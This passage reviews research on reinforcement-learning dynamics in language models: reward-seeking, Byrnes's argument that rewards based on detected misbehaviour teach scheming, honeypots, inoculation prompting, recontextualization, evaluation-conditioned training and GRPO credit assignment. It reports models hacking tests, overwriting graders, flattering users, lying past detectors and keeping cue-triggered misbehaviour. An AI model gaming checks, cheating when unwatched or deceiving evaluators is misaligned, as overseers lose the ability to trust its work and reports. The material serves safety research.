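In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but the effect did not replicate. Reinforcement learning may therefore increase reward-seeking in some training runs but not in others. The failure is hard to interpret by itself, though, because Højmark and colleagues warn that a poor set-up can also produce a null result. They revised their own documents and training recipe many times before the method worked.

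### Why the starting point matters

When two rules earn the same reward, the one that is more common at the start has an advantage. Geodesic, a group that studies how a model's earlier training affects later reinforcement learning, shows this with a toy model. The learner chooses among a few behaviours and has a separate preference θ for each. On average, an update changes the preference for behaviour a by:

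Δθₐ = α · π(a) · (r(a) − r̄)

Here π(a) is how often the learner chooses the behaviour, r(a) is the behaviour's reward, and r̄ is the learner's average reward. The last factor is the advantage. Two behaviours with equal rewards have equal advantages, but the more common one gets the larger update and so becomes more common still.

Suppose a model completes a task to help the user on 20% of attempts, completes it to please the grader on 10%, and fails on the rest. Success earns a reward of 1 for either reason. By the time the model succeeds on 99% of attempts, it does so to help the user on about 92.5% of attempts and to please the grader on about 6.5%. The ratio has grown from 2:1 to about 14:1, even though both reasons earned the same reward. If the starting percentages had been swapped, the model would have ended up completing the task mostly to please the grader, and its scores during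 training would have been identical.

Geodesic's simulations include a case where two motives succeed equally often on the training tasks, but one of them fails outside training. Runs that started with different mixtures of the two had indistinguishable training curves but diverged on new tasks. With small batches, chance could also determine the outcome, because whichever behaviour came up more often in the first few samples tended to take over.

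A head start can also delay a behaviour that earns more reward. Geodesic considers a model that can solve 80% of its tasks honestly, while a cheating method always gets full reward. Suppose the model starts with 20% honest attempts, 2% cheating and 78% failures. Cheating has the larger advantage, 0.82 compared with 0.62, but honest attempts are ten times as common, so the preference for them grows more than seven times as fast. Later, the model might be honest 98% of the time and cheat 2% of the time. Honest attempts then earn 0.8 on average, slightly less than the overall average of 0.804, so further training moves the model towards cheating. In this toy model, a head start permanently determines which of several equally rewarded rules the model learns, but it only delays the switch to a better-rewarded rule.

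The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies a formula of the same form to the training of a language model. Across 318 training runs, a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning and its advantage under the reward were together a more accurate predictor of how common it became than its earlier frequency alone. This supports the general idea that frequency and advantage work together, but motives are harder to count than behaviour.

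### Does more varied training favour reward-seeking?

Geodesic's model has only one task. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 post, presents another toy model with many tasks. On each attempt, the learner either reasons about the reward or uses a local method that works without such reasoning. For each task, the model tracks how often the learner reasons about reward and how well it does with each approach. Practice improves whichever approach the learner uses, and both can eventually reach perfect performance.

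On a single task, the learner can come to rely on reward-seeking because it works better from the start and the local method improves too slowly to catch up, or because both work equally well at first and reward-seeking improves faster. Otherwise the learner comes to rely on the local method and ends up with high scores but no habit of thinking about reward.

Adding tasks strengthens habits that carry over between them. Suppose practice on one task counts for 5% as much on each of the others. With 100 tasks, a habit that is useful everywhere improves almost six times as fast as it would on one task, since 1 + 99 × 0.05 is 5.95. A trick that works on only one task gains nothing from the others. In the post's simulations, reward-seeking could therefore start out very rare and still dominate if there were enough different tasks. The number of tasks required increased with its initial rarity,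 following close to a power law. For example, if making the habit ten times rarer tripled the number of tasks required, making it a hundred times rarer would multiply that number by nine.

The result holds if reward-seeking gives the learner better scores on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as the local methods do. The post presents these as assumptions to test, and calls several of the model's simplifications unrealistic. One is that a learner that reasons about reward gains nothing from ordinary improvement at a task. A commenter raised the more basic objection that arithmetic also carries over widely and isn't reward-seeking. More varied training should favour any broadly useful skill, including the ones developers want, so the argument doesn't single out reward-seeking unless reward-seeking adds something those skills lack.

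In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues later developed Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They checked it on several models and training set-ups, and hope such measurements will give researchers a shared way to test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. The toy model's hypothesis about varied training still needs a test of this kind.

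Larian and colleagues recommend varied environments for reducing ambiguity, which is compatible with the toy model. Moving the coin eliminates rules that depend on the coin's location. Rules that work everywhere survive, including both "do what the developers want" and "do what the grader rewards". More variety can separate these two only if they conflict in some tasks and the grader then rewards what the developers want. But such a grader would still give full reward to a model that does whatever the grader rewards.

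### "Do not do it" and "do not get caught"

In the dog example, a camera was enough to fill in the missing cell of the table. Byrnes (2025), in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, argues that no monitoring will be good enough to do the same for a capable AI. He calls a reward function *behaviourist* if it depends only on what an outside observer could see, meaning the AI's actions and the state of the world. Under such a function, a penalty for lying is really a penalty for detected lying. The *scheming* in the title means pretending to cooperate while secretly looking for opportunities to do something seriously harmful.

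Suppose breaking a rule yields a reward of 1 if reviewers miss it and −5 if they catch it. They catch 95% of violations in closely watched tasks and 10% in the rest.

| | Break the rule | Follow the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closely watched task | −4.7 on average | 0 |
| Loosely watched task | +0.4 on average | 0 |

Here training covers all four cells, and the rewards favour the wrong rule. A learner that never breaks the rule earns 0, while one that breaks it only in loosely watched tasks earns a net positive reward. In Byrnes's terms, the reward function reinforces "follow rules" inconsistently and "follow rules unless we can get away with it" consistently, so the second motive prevails over time. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) likewise warn that penalising the cheating a monitor detects can teach a model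 to cheat undetected.

The argument requires a cue that lets the learner tell the two kinds of task apart. Without one, if the two kinds were equally common, breaking the rule would lower its reward by 2.15 on average and it would do best never to try. This is the benefit of *honeypots*, fake opportunities to misbehave that look like real ones. Byrnes accepts that honeypots may make an AI behave but denies that they change what it wants. He compares the AI to a prisoner who has been caught and punished for several escape attempts. If a riot leaves the gates open and the guards dead, the prisoner will still escape, because the failed attempts only taught him which escapes don't work. Byrnes also expects very capable AIs to learn to recognise honeypots.

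A learner can come to prefer a rule with an exception over the simpler "follow the rules" if the exception helps to predict reward. Byrnes points out that game-playing programs already learn such exceptions. In Pac-Man, for example, they learn to avoid the ghosts except when the ghosts turn blue. Simplicity can decide between two rules that predict reward equally well, but these two no longer do once the learner has gained something from an undetected violation.

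Another objection is that companies already train chat models on human ratings without producing schemers. Byrnes thinks this training is too weak to count as a test, because most of those models' abilities come from imitating text. His main concern is a future AI that learns and plans somewhat as a brain does, and he extends the argument to language models only if reinforcement learning becomes the main source of their abilities. The rise in grader gaps during o3's training is some evidence in that direction. It shows behaviour coming to depend on beliefs about the grader, which is far from secretly planning harm.

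One reader of the post pointed out that rewards cover a limited period. Training rewards secretly gathering power only if the benefits arrive before the episode is scored, which at present happens soon. On this view, scheming might happen, but Byrnes overstates the case by calling such reward functions doomed. Byrnes answered that people pursue plans that extend far beyond the timescale of any reward they have experienced; his ten-year-old son, for example, has a thirty-year career plan. Another reader expected episodes to lengthen anyway as companies train models on longer projects.

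The reader who raised the time limit also objected that overseers don't have to be perfect. Other AIs could help check the work, and they would only need to be good enough that the model in training couldn't exploit them systematically. In the example above, catching a sixth of violations in the loosely watched tasks would remove the advantage of breaking the rule. The reader suggested starting with trusted humans and using each generation of assistants to oversee the next. Byrnes conceded that this answered his argument as written and revised the passage, but he still doubts the plan for other reasons. He maintains that a few undetected violations are enough to give an AI a taste for them, just as a child who enjoys climbing trees may come to want to go into space.

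Byrnes thinks rewards that depend on an AI's thoughts as well as its actions might avoid the problem, and that human social instincts work partly this way. A reader replied that this would only move the problem, because a program that rewards internal signs of sincerity but detects them imperfectly can reward the learner for producing those signs without being sincere. Byrnes partly agreed, since he thinks his argument also applies to some rewards that depend on thoughts, such as rewards for curiosity.

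## Changing the cue during training

Suppose visitors always pet a dog that jumps up at them. The owner can't stop the petting, but can say "up" whenever a visitor arrives. The dog may then learn to jump only when it hears "up". The petting hasn't changed, but it now strengthens jumping in response to a cue the owner controls.

Researchers try something similar with language models when they can't fix a flawed reward. Many rewards allow *reward hacking*, where the model earns a high score in a way the designer didn't intend, for example by writing a program that passes the visible tests and fails on everything else. The researchers keep the reward the same but change the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. They hope to bring the hacking under stimulus control, so that it doesn't appear under ordinary prompts.

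### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

In *inoculation prompting*, the training examples include an added instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, and the instruction is removed when people use the model. Two groups introduced the method in October 2025. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) applied it to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. In one experiment, every example was a program that returned the right value for a single visible test and failed on others. The added instruction was to write code that works only on the provided test.

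With two of the four instructions tested, the model wrote correct programs more often than before training, even though it had trained only on hacks, which could still teach it syntax and how to follow a request. Instructions unrelated to hacking worked much less well. The method also reduced toxic replies, agreement with users' wrong answers, and a false association between a restaurant review's topic and its score. But small changes in wording could matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced agreement with wrong answers far more than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

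Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in the other paper with the main title *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they told the model in the training prompt that it always speaks Spanish, it later answered in English but still often used capitals. They also studied *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow fault, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this wider misbehaviour on three datasets, though the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

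Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, so there is less pressure to change the model's general behaviour during training. The formula from the sofa example shows how this could work. Here b is a general preference for cheating, and c is a preference for cheating that counts only when the instruction is present. At first b is −4, so the learner rarely cheats. Training continues until b reaches 4 if there is no instruction, or until b + c reaches 4 if there is one.

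| Instruction during training | Starting value of c | Cheating under the training prompt, before training | Final value of b | Cheating without the instruction, after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Not used | 1.8% | 4 | 98.2% |
| Irrelevant | 0 | 1.8% | 0 | 50% |
| Asks for cheating | 6 | 88.1% | −3 | 4.7% |

Without an instruction, b has to rise by 8. With an irrelevant instruction, b and c each rise by 4. If the instruction already produces cheating, b and c share a rise of only 2, so b hardly changes. This fits Wichers and colleagues' finding that the best instructions are usually those that draw out the most unwanted behaviour before training. The correlation between how much of this behaviour an instruction drew out and how well it worked was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, the model didn't follow the instructions before training, so they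 couldn't be ranked this way.

The middle row matters because some of the benefit may not depend on what the instruction means. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) tried irrelevant training prompts, such as facts about honey or Venus, in seven set-ups. In several, these prompts also suppressed what the model had learned. The inoculation prompts often suppressed wanted behaviour too, which the formula predicts for any behaviour that the instruction doesn't already produce. Using thousands of rephrasings restored much of the wanted behaviour, but often brought back the unwanted behaviour too. Riché and Warncke still think that inoculation has a real effect when it works well, but they couldn't determine its size.

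Suppressing a mistake also doesn't teach a model the right answer. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy*, an ICML 2026 paper, examines how models respond to a user's wrong solution to a maths problem. Placing the instruction after the user's message reduced agreement by 20.9 percentage points on average. Yet in every condition, the models properly corrected the user in fewer than 0.6% of responses. Instead, they refused, gave no usable answer, or kept the user's mistake while appearing to disagree.

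### Inoculation during reinforcement learning

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's 2025 test of inoculation in reinforcement learning on coding tasks that a model could cheat on. Models that learned to cheat also became misaligned in other settings. A training prompt that presented cheating as acceptable reduced this wider misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has started using the technique to train Claude.

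Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and hinted to the model that it could cheat by exiting before the tests ran or by writing the expected outputs into the program. One training prompt said that the only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. Models that learned to cheat under such prompts were about as well behaved elsewhere as models that never learned to cheat. However, Jose and Stastny note that another replication, on different models, found no measurable benefit.

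They also tried to teach the model this view of cheating beforehand, using about 56,000 synthetic documents. Its answers were then favourable to reward hacking, and it defended the view in debate. But when it later learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models without any inoculation. Teaching the view beforehand therefore increased misalignment, although stating it in the prompt at the time of the reward had worked.

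Inoculation can also suppress the cheating itself. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models cheated nearly 100% of the time when given the training instruction and almost never without it.

Alex Mallen, one of Wichers's co-authors, observes that general instructions work well in reinforcement learning, whereas supervised fine-tuning needs more specific ones. A likely reason is that in reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers after reading the instruction, so the instruction has already led it to whatever form of cheating it uses. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on answers written by someone else, and a general permission to cheat may not make the particular hack in those answers more likely.

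If the model is given permission to cheat while it is choosing what to try, it may try cheating more often and learn to cheat sooner.

### Recontextualization

*Recontextualization* avoids this by using one prompt to generate answers and another to train on them. Each round has three steps:

1. The model answers under a prompt that discourages the misbehaviour, such as an instruction to be honest.
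2. The usual reward scores the answer.
3. The training program replaces the prompt with a more permissive one, such as an instruction to lie, and updates the model as if it had answered that prompt.

A model can generate an answer under a prompt that asks for honesty, then be trained on that answer under a prompt that tells it to lie. If the answer was honest, rewarding it teaches the model to be honest even when told to lie. If the answer was a lie that fooled the scorer, the reward strengthens lying only when the model is told to lie. An ordinary prompt can replace either one, as long as the training prompt is more permissive than the prompt used to generate the answer.

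Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) report in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* that recontextualization reduced four kinds of misbehaviour: writing to the scoring criteria, fitting code to incorrect tests, overwriting the program that checks the code, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 mini wrote answers to tasks with easily gamed criteria, such as containing certain keywords. The researchers trained it on the highest-scoring of 50 attempts. A language model rated from 0 to 10 how much its answers exploited the criteria. Using a prompt that discouraged exploitation during generation and one that encouraged it during training lowered the exploitation rating by 0.34 compared with before training. Using the same prompt for both steps raised the rating, whichever prompt it was.

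In the coding experiment, the model saw three tests, and the first was always wrong. After standard training, up to about 33% of its programs were hacks that passed all three. With recontextualization, about 11% were hacks and more than 53% were correct.

To test sycophancy, the researchers deliberately used a reward that favoured both good answers and flattery. Recontextualized models were less sycophantic than models with standard training, and their answers were about as good. They scored roughly 16.5 on the reward the researchers cared about, compared with 15.5 for standard training.

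The method did less well when the original reward was already accurate. An earlier version of the work trained Llama-3.1-8B with a lie detector. When the detector caught 70% of lies, the reward favoured lies that escaped it, and recontextualization prevented the large rise in deception that standard training caused. When the detector caught 95%, standard training was better on both measures:

| | Deceptive answers | True reward |
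| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 11.2% | 0.92 |
| Standard training | 4.4% | 1.90 |
| Recontextualization | 6.0% | 1.71 |

A developer who doesn't know how accurate the reward is can't tell which of these cases applies. Recontextualization can also make a model worse at following instructions. With the weaker detector, accuracy on an instruction-following test fell from 68% to as low as 51%, compared with about 65% after standard training. This makes sense if many training examples pair an instruction to lie with an honest answer, because they teach the model to ignore instructions.

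As with inoculation, the meaning of the prompt explains only part of the effect. The training algorithm also limits updates on answers that are unlikely under the new prompt, which keeps the model closer to where it started. So even random instructions could reduce deception, though relevant ones made a difference too.

### Labelling the evaluator

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) uses a cue that describes the source of the feedback instead of permitting a behaviour. Each training example has a label describing the kind of evaluator that judged it. When people use the model, the label describes a better evaluator than any in training. The paper calls its two small experiments proofs of concept.

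In the first, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on political articles written from four viewpoints, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. Each article's label named its viewpoint. The test label was "UNBIASED", which never appeared in training. A language model judged whether the answers treated opposing sides equally.

| Training | Even-handed answers |
| --- | --- |
| None | 82.0% |
| No labels | 49.8% |
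| Labels in random order | 49.4% |
| Correct labels | 64.8% |

Correct labels recovered a little under half of what was lost by training on biased articles. The result with random labels rules out the possibility that any extra text would have helped. But the judge and the model that wrote the articles came from the same family, so Harris and colleagues treat the result as indicating only the direction of the effect.

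In the second experiment, Qwen2.5-7B had to say whether a user's answer to an addition problem was right. If the answer was wrong, saying so earned a reward of 1 and agreeing earned s, a number between 0.5 and 1.5 that represented how easily the evaluator could be misled. If s is spread evenly over this range, agreeing also earns 1 on average, so the reward doesn't favor honesty in a model that sees no label for s. A model that sees the label can learn to be honest when s is below 1 and to agree when s is above 1.

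With a test label of 0%, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% after training without labels and 47.6% after training with random labels. Its accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 51.5% without labels and 48.4% with random labels. The model learned to use the label in six of the nine runs and stayed sycophantic in the other three.

This is weaker evidence than it might seem that the model can generalise to a better evaluator. Training had already rewarded honesty whenever s was below 1, so the model only had to continue that pattern. The political experiment was a harder test, because the model had no unbiased articles to learn from.

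### What each method assumes

The methods rely on different ideas about how a model generalises from one prompt to another:

| Method | Prompt when the model answers | Prompt when the model learns | Prompt in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inoculation in supervised fine-tuning | None, as the answers already exist | Asks for the misbehaviour | Ordinary |
| Inoculation in reinforcement learning | Permits the misbehaviour | The same | Ordinary |
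| Recontextualization | Discourages the misbehaviour, or ordinary | More permissive | Ordinary |
| Evaluation-conditioned training | Describes the evaluator | The same | Describes a better evaluator |

Inoculation works only if the model treats the permissive prompt and the ordinary one as different situations. Otherwise, the misbehaviour carries over to the ordinary prompt. Recontextualization partly needs the model to treat them as similar, because good behaviour learned under a permissive prompt has to carry over to ordinary ones. It also needs a model that can behave well when asked, or there will be few good answers to train on.

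Inoculation and recontextualization require the developer to have some idea of what could go wrong. Evaluation-conditioned training requires an accurate description of the evaluator, which may be just as hard to write if nobody knows the evaluator's faults. It also assumes that the model understands the labels well enough to work out what an unfamiliar evaluator would prefer.

### When the permissive prompt returns

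The main objection to inoculation is that it may only make the misbehaviour depend on a cue, rather than remove it. In the cheating example, the inoculated learner cheats 4.7% of the time under ordinary prompts. But b + c is still 4, so it cheats 98.2% of the time when the prompt includes the instruction again.

Dubiński and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-4.1. To a larger set of harmless examples, they added 90 questions that asked for the same unusual answer format and had answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of responses to questions in that format. The researchers then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no added instruction at test time, seven of the ten claimed to be Hitler in at most 1% of responses. When they restored the instruction, the rate was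 close to 100%, so inoculation had strengthened the behaviour in that context more than ordinary training had.

Other prompts also triggered the behavior. Some models showed it in response to "When roleplaying, be funny!", and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" triggered it at substantial rates. A developer therefore can't prevent the problem just by blocking the original instruction. With a different inoculation prompt, only close copies of that prompt triggered the behavior, so such broad triggering is possible but not necessarily typical.

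The risk seems lower in conditions closer to Anthropic's. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions. When the exact instruction returned, 11.6% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if it had trained on its own answers, compared with 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. In a separate test on DeepSeek-V3.1, including the reasoning behind each answer lowered the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%. These experiments still used supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show what happens after reinforcement learning.

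Other tests under permissive prompts had mixed results. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made two of six models more likely to misbehave on request. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from around 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models and that some protection remained when the inoculation prompt was present.

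Recontextualization should do better on such tests because the model practises good behaviour under permissive prompts. It did better in both experiments, though it didn't eliminate the bad behaviour. In the coding experiment, when the test prompt encouraged hacks, the model wrote them in more than 60% of programs after standard training and in fewer than 35% after recontextualization. In the lie-detector experiment, when told to lie, the model deceived about 97% of the time after standard training, 88% before any training and 80% after recontextualization.

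Evaluation-conditioned training deliberately makes the model's behavior depend on context. In the addition experiment, the model accepted more wrong answers when the label described a more easily misled evaluator. Anyone who can change the label can therefore bring the sycophancy back.

### Making the trigger narrower

If every training example carries the inoculation prompt, the model gets no direct evidence of how to behave without it. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) supply that evidence with a small set of clean examples, which show the wanted behaviour without the unwanted one. These made up 5% of the data, but the researchers repeated them until they took up 25% of training. The clean examples had varied ordinary prompts, while the others kept the inoculation prompt.

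In all six set-ups, when prompts didn't ask for the unwanted behaviour, the models showed it less often than they did after standard inoculation. On average, they also kept more of the wanted behaviour. Putting bad examples among the clean ones greatly increased the unwanted behaviour, whereas inoculating good examples by mistake did little harm. A developer who is unsure about an example should therefore inoculate it.

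This doesn't stop the model from misbehaving when the inoculation prompt returns. Dymkiewicz and colleagues reduced that misbehaviour too by replacing some of the bad examples under the inoculation prompt with clean ones. The effect was roughly proportional, so replacing half of the bad examples removed about half of the unwanted behaviour. In another version, they trained the model to misbehave mainly when the prompt also contained a password, which a developer could delete from users' messages.

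*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes a more direct approach, which puts the inoculation prompt back after training and teaches the model to answer as it would without the prompt.

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replace the instruction with a removable set of extra weights. They train these weights to produce the unwanted behaviour, freeze them while the model learns its task, then remove them. This can work even for behaviour that no prompt produces. In one test, the training answers were in French encoded with a cipher that the model didn't know. With the extra weights, the model learned to write French without reliably learning the cipher. Inoculation prompting didn't stop it from learning the cipher. The simplest version of the method left fewer and weaker unexpected triggers than inoculation prompting, but models also kept less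 of the wanted behaviour.

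## One score for a long answer in language models

Inoculation and recontextualization change the prompt paired with a reward, but not how the training program divides that reward across the answer. A language model writes one *token* at a time, each a word or part of a word, and an answer can run to tens of thousands of tokens. In training on maths or code, the model often gets only an *outcome reward*, one score at the end, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

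### How GRPO uses the score

One widely used algorithm for training on such scores is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a critic to estimate how well the model will do. GRPO instead has the model answer the same question several times and compares the scores:

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

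Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and the mean and standard deviation are calculated over the rewards for the whole group. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that every token of an answer gets this same number as its advantage.

Suppose the question is "What is 15% of 80?" and the model writes four answers:

| Answer | Working | Reward | Advantage of every token |
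| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10% is 8 and 5% is 4, so 12 | 1 | +1 |
| B | 10% is 8 and 5% is 4, so 14 | 0 | −1 |
| C | 80 divided by 15 is about 5.3 | 0 | −1 |
| D | 10% is 8 and 5% is 5. No, 5% is 4, so 12 | 1 | +1 |

The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so a right answer gets (1 − 0.5) / 0.5, or +1, and a wrong one gets −1. The update makes the slip "5% is 5" in answer D more probable because D ended up right, and it makes the two correct steps in answer B less probable because B ended up wrong.

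Some programs divide by the slightly larger sample standard deviation, which gives ±0.87, and others don't divide at all, which gives ±0.5. Dividing gives rare outcomes more weight. If only one of eight answers is right, its tokens get +2.65 and the other seven answers' tokens get −0.38. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

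"Every token" means every token the model wrote. When a model uses a search engine, the results appear in the same text as its own words. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that the training program must skip the search results, or it will reinforce text the model did not write.

### Why one score weakens over a long task

The slip in answer D earned +1 this time, but answers that contain it will be right less often than others. If 30% of them are right, compared with 50% of all answers, the slip's average advantage is (0.3 − 0.5) / 0.5, or −0.4, and the model learns to avoid it. The same averaging keeps the warehouse robot from learning to beep.

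Learning from one score per answer takes many answers. Suppose a good choice at one step gives a 55% chance of success and a bad choice gives 45%. The good choice has an average advantage of +0.1, but each answer gives it about +1 or −1. The model has to make that choice about 400 times before the total signal in the right direction is twice as large as the typical noise. If the choice matters only a tenth as much, the model has to make it about 40,000 times. Long tasks tend to contain many choices with such small effects.

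Zhang's survey gives typical lengths for several sets of tasks. An *agent* in this table is a model that works in *turns*. In each turn it writes some text, takes an action such as a search or a command, and then sees the result.

| Task | Turns | Tokens | Points where a choice matters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 1 | 200–800 | 3–10 steps |
| Harder maths (MATH) | 1 | 1,000–5,000 | 5–20 steps |
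| Competition maths (AIME) | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more | 20–100 steps |
| Simulated shopping and household tasks | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 | 5–20 turns |
| Using websites (WebArena) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 | 10–30 turns |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench) | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more | 20–100 or more turns |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 | 50–100 or more turns |

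If an agent calls the wrong tool on turn 3 and does everything else correctly, GRPO gives the dozens of correct turns the same penalty as the wrong one. Zhang estimates that the signal for each action is roughly 100 times weaker over 100 turns than over one, but later cautions that the noise also depends on the baseline and on how the runs vary. Zhang's survey also describes the "echo trap", a pattern researchers found in which agents trained on a single final score came to repeat the same safe actions.

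An agent can still learn a good deal from a single score. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 14 billion parameters to fix software over as many as 50 turns. Training with GRPO and a single pass-or-fail score raised the share of problems it solved in SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of real software issues, from about 23% to 36.4%. The argument for finer credit is therefore that training on a single score wastes much of the information in each run. Methods for assigning finer credit differ in what they measure to recover that information.

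### Continuing from the middle of an answer

One way to find out whether a step helped is to stop the model just before and just after it, let it finish several times from each point, and compare the success rates. VinePPO, a 2025 method, does this. Suppose it lets the model finish answer D ten times from each of four points:

| Text so far | Continuations that end with 12 | Credit for the latest step |
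| --- | --- | --- |
| The question only | 5 of 10 | |
| "10% is 8" | 7 of 10 | +0.2 |
| "and 5% is 5" | 2 of 10 | −0.5 |
| "No, 5% is 4" | 9 of 10 | +0.7 |

The slip now gets negative credit although the answer was right, and the correction gets the most credit. Unlike the correction bonuses for two-attempt training, these credits don't reward a model for making an error on purpose and then fixing it, because the correction mostly regains the credit lost by the slip.

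The method takes a lot of computation, and its estimates are noisy. Ten continuations from a point with a true success rate of 50% give an estimate that is typically off by 16 percentage points. That is accurate enough to detect the slip, but not a step that changes the success rate by 5 points. Halving the noise takes four times as many continuations.

Researchers can avoid some of this work by checking fewer points. One method divides the answer into segments where the reasoning moves from one subproblem to another. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), the model marks the boundaries of its own thoughts as it writes. It can then return to a faulty thought and try again. The paper argues that single tokens are too small a unit for credit when the only reward comes at the end, and that boundaries added afterwards may split a thought.

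### Scoring steps with a trained judge

A *process reward model* scores each step of an answer. To train one called Math-Shepherd, researchers sampled continuations from many steps and labelled a step correct if enough of its continuations reached the right answer. The model learns to predict these labels, so it can score new answers with less computation than repeating the sampling would take.

GRPO can use these scores too. It normalises the step scores across the group and gives each token the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. Suppose an answer has three steps with normalised scores of +0.5, −1 and +1. Tokens in the first step get +0.5, those in the second get 0, and those in the third get +1. The faulty second step receives no penalty because the third step's positive score cancels its negative one.

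The PURE method replaces the sum with the lowest score still to come, so that a model can't offset an error with high-scoring filler. The three steps then get −1, −1 and +1, so the faulty second step is now penalized, but so is the sound step before it.

Judging is harder when the model is an agent. A judge can check a line of algebra in isolation, but the value of a search depends on what the search engine returns. One method, SWEET-RL, gives the judge information that the agent lacks, such as the correct answer. Another, CAPO, has the model criticise its own steps, which avoids training a separate judge but may lead the model to overrate its work. Zhang treats all such scores as predictions of credit until someone has compared them with what happens when the model continues from the scored steps.

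### Crediting whole turns

An agent may write several hundred tokens to make one decision, so some methods give the whole turn a single advantage. One of them, GiGPO, finds points where different runs reached the same state, such as the same page of a shop's website, and compares what the agent did next in each run. This requires no extra runs, but states have to recur, and two agents that have each edited a large program twenty times will rarely have identical files.

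The CARL method concentrates training on the turns where the model's choice of action was most uncertain. In the reported tests, it matched ordinary training with 72% fewer updates. Zhang warns that uncertainty is only a proxy for importance. It can be high when a model is choosing between two equally good search phrases, and low when the model makes the decisive mistake.

### Trying an alternative from the same state

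The most direct test of a decision is to go back and make a different one. Li and colleagues do this for software agents, whose surroundings a program can save and restore. Their method, Counterfactual Rollout Replay (CRR), works as follows:

1. The agent works on a task to the end, and tests show whether its solution passes.
2. The training program picks up to four decisions from the run. It favours decisions where the model was uncertain and those that change something, such as editing a file.
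3. For each one, it restores the files and the conversation as they were, has the model choose a different action, and lets it continue to the end.
4. The original decision gets the original run's reward minus the new run's reward. All other decisions keep the ordinary group-based advantage.

If the original run passed and the alternative failed, the decision gets +1. If both passed or both failed, it gets 0.

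The extra runs take time, so Li and colleagues compared CRR with GRPO after 40 hours of training on the same eight processors. The model trained with CRR solved 41.7% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, and the one trained with GRPO solved 36.7%, even though GRPO collected 37,824 full runs and CRR only 24,000. They also tested whether the extra runs helped only by finding better solutions to learn from. In a shorter experiment, training on an alternative whenever it did better raised the score from 33.3% to 34.4%, while using the same number of alternatives to assign credit raised it to 36.2%.

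CRR's advantage depends on restoration using little of the budget. When the researchers counted saving, restoring and replaying as using twice as much, with the total budget unchanged, CRR's score fell from 36.2% to 34.8%. When they counted these steps as using four times as much, it fell to 33.2%, slightly below GRPO's 33.4%. These figures come from one training run for each setting.

### Keeping the luck the same

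Restoring the state doesn't remove all the noise, because the two runs can still differ in luck after the decision. Suppose the original action succeeds 55% of the time, the alternative succeeds 45% of the time, and the runs are independent. The original action succeeds while the alternative fails in 30% of comparisons. The reverse happens in 20%, and the decision then gets credit with the wrong sign.

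Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Same Luck, Different Choice*, reduce this noise for agents that answer questions with a search engine. A language model uses random numbers to help choose each token. Their method, TWICE, changes one decision and then reuses the original run's random numbers for the turns that follow. If the decision made little difference, the two runs tend to produce the same text and end the same way, so the decision gets 0. In the ideal case, the 55% and 45% actions would have different outcomes in only 10% of comparisons, always in favour of the better one.

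TWICE reduced the share of credit with the wrong sign from 21.7% with independent runs to 6.9%. Surio and colleagues also trained two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model with several of the methods above. The table gives the average percentage of exactly correct answers on seven sets of questions, and the tokens each method generated relative to GRPO.

| Method | What it compares | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters | Tokens |
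| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
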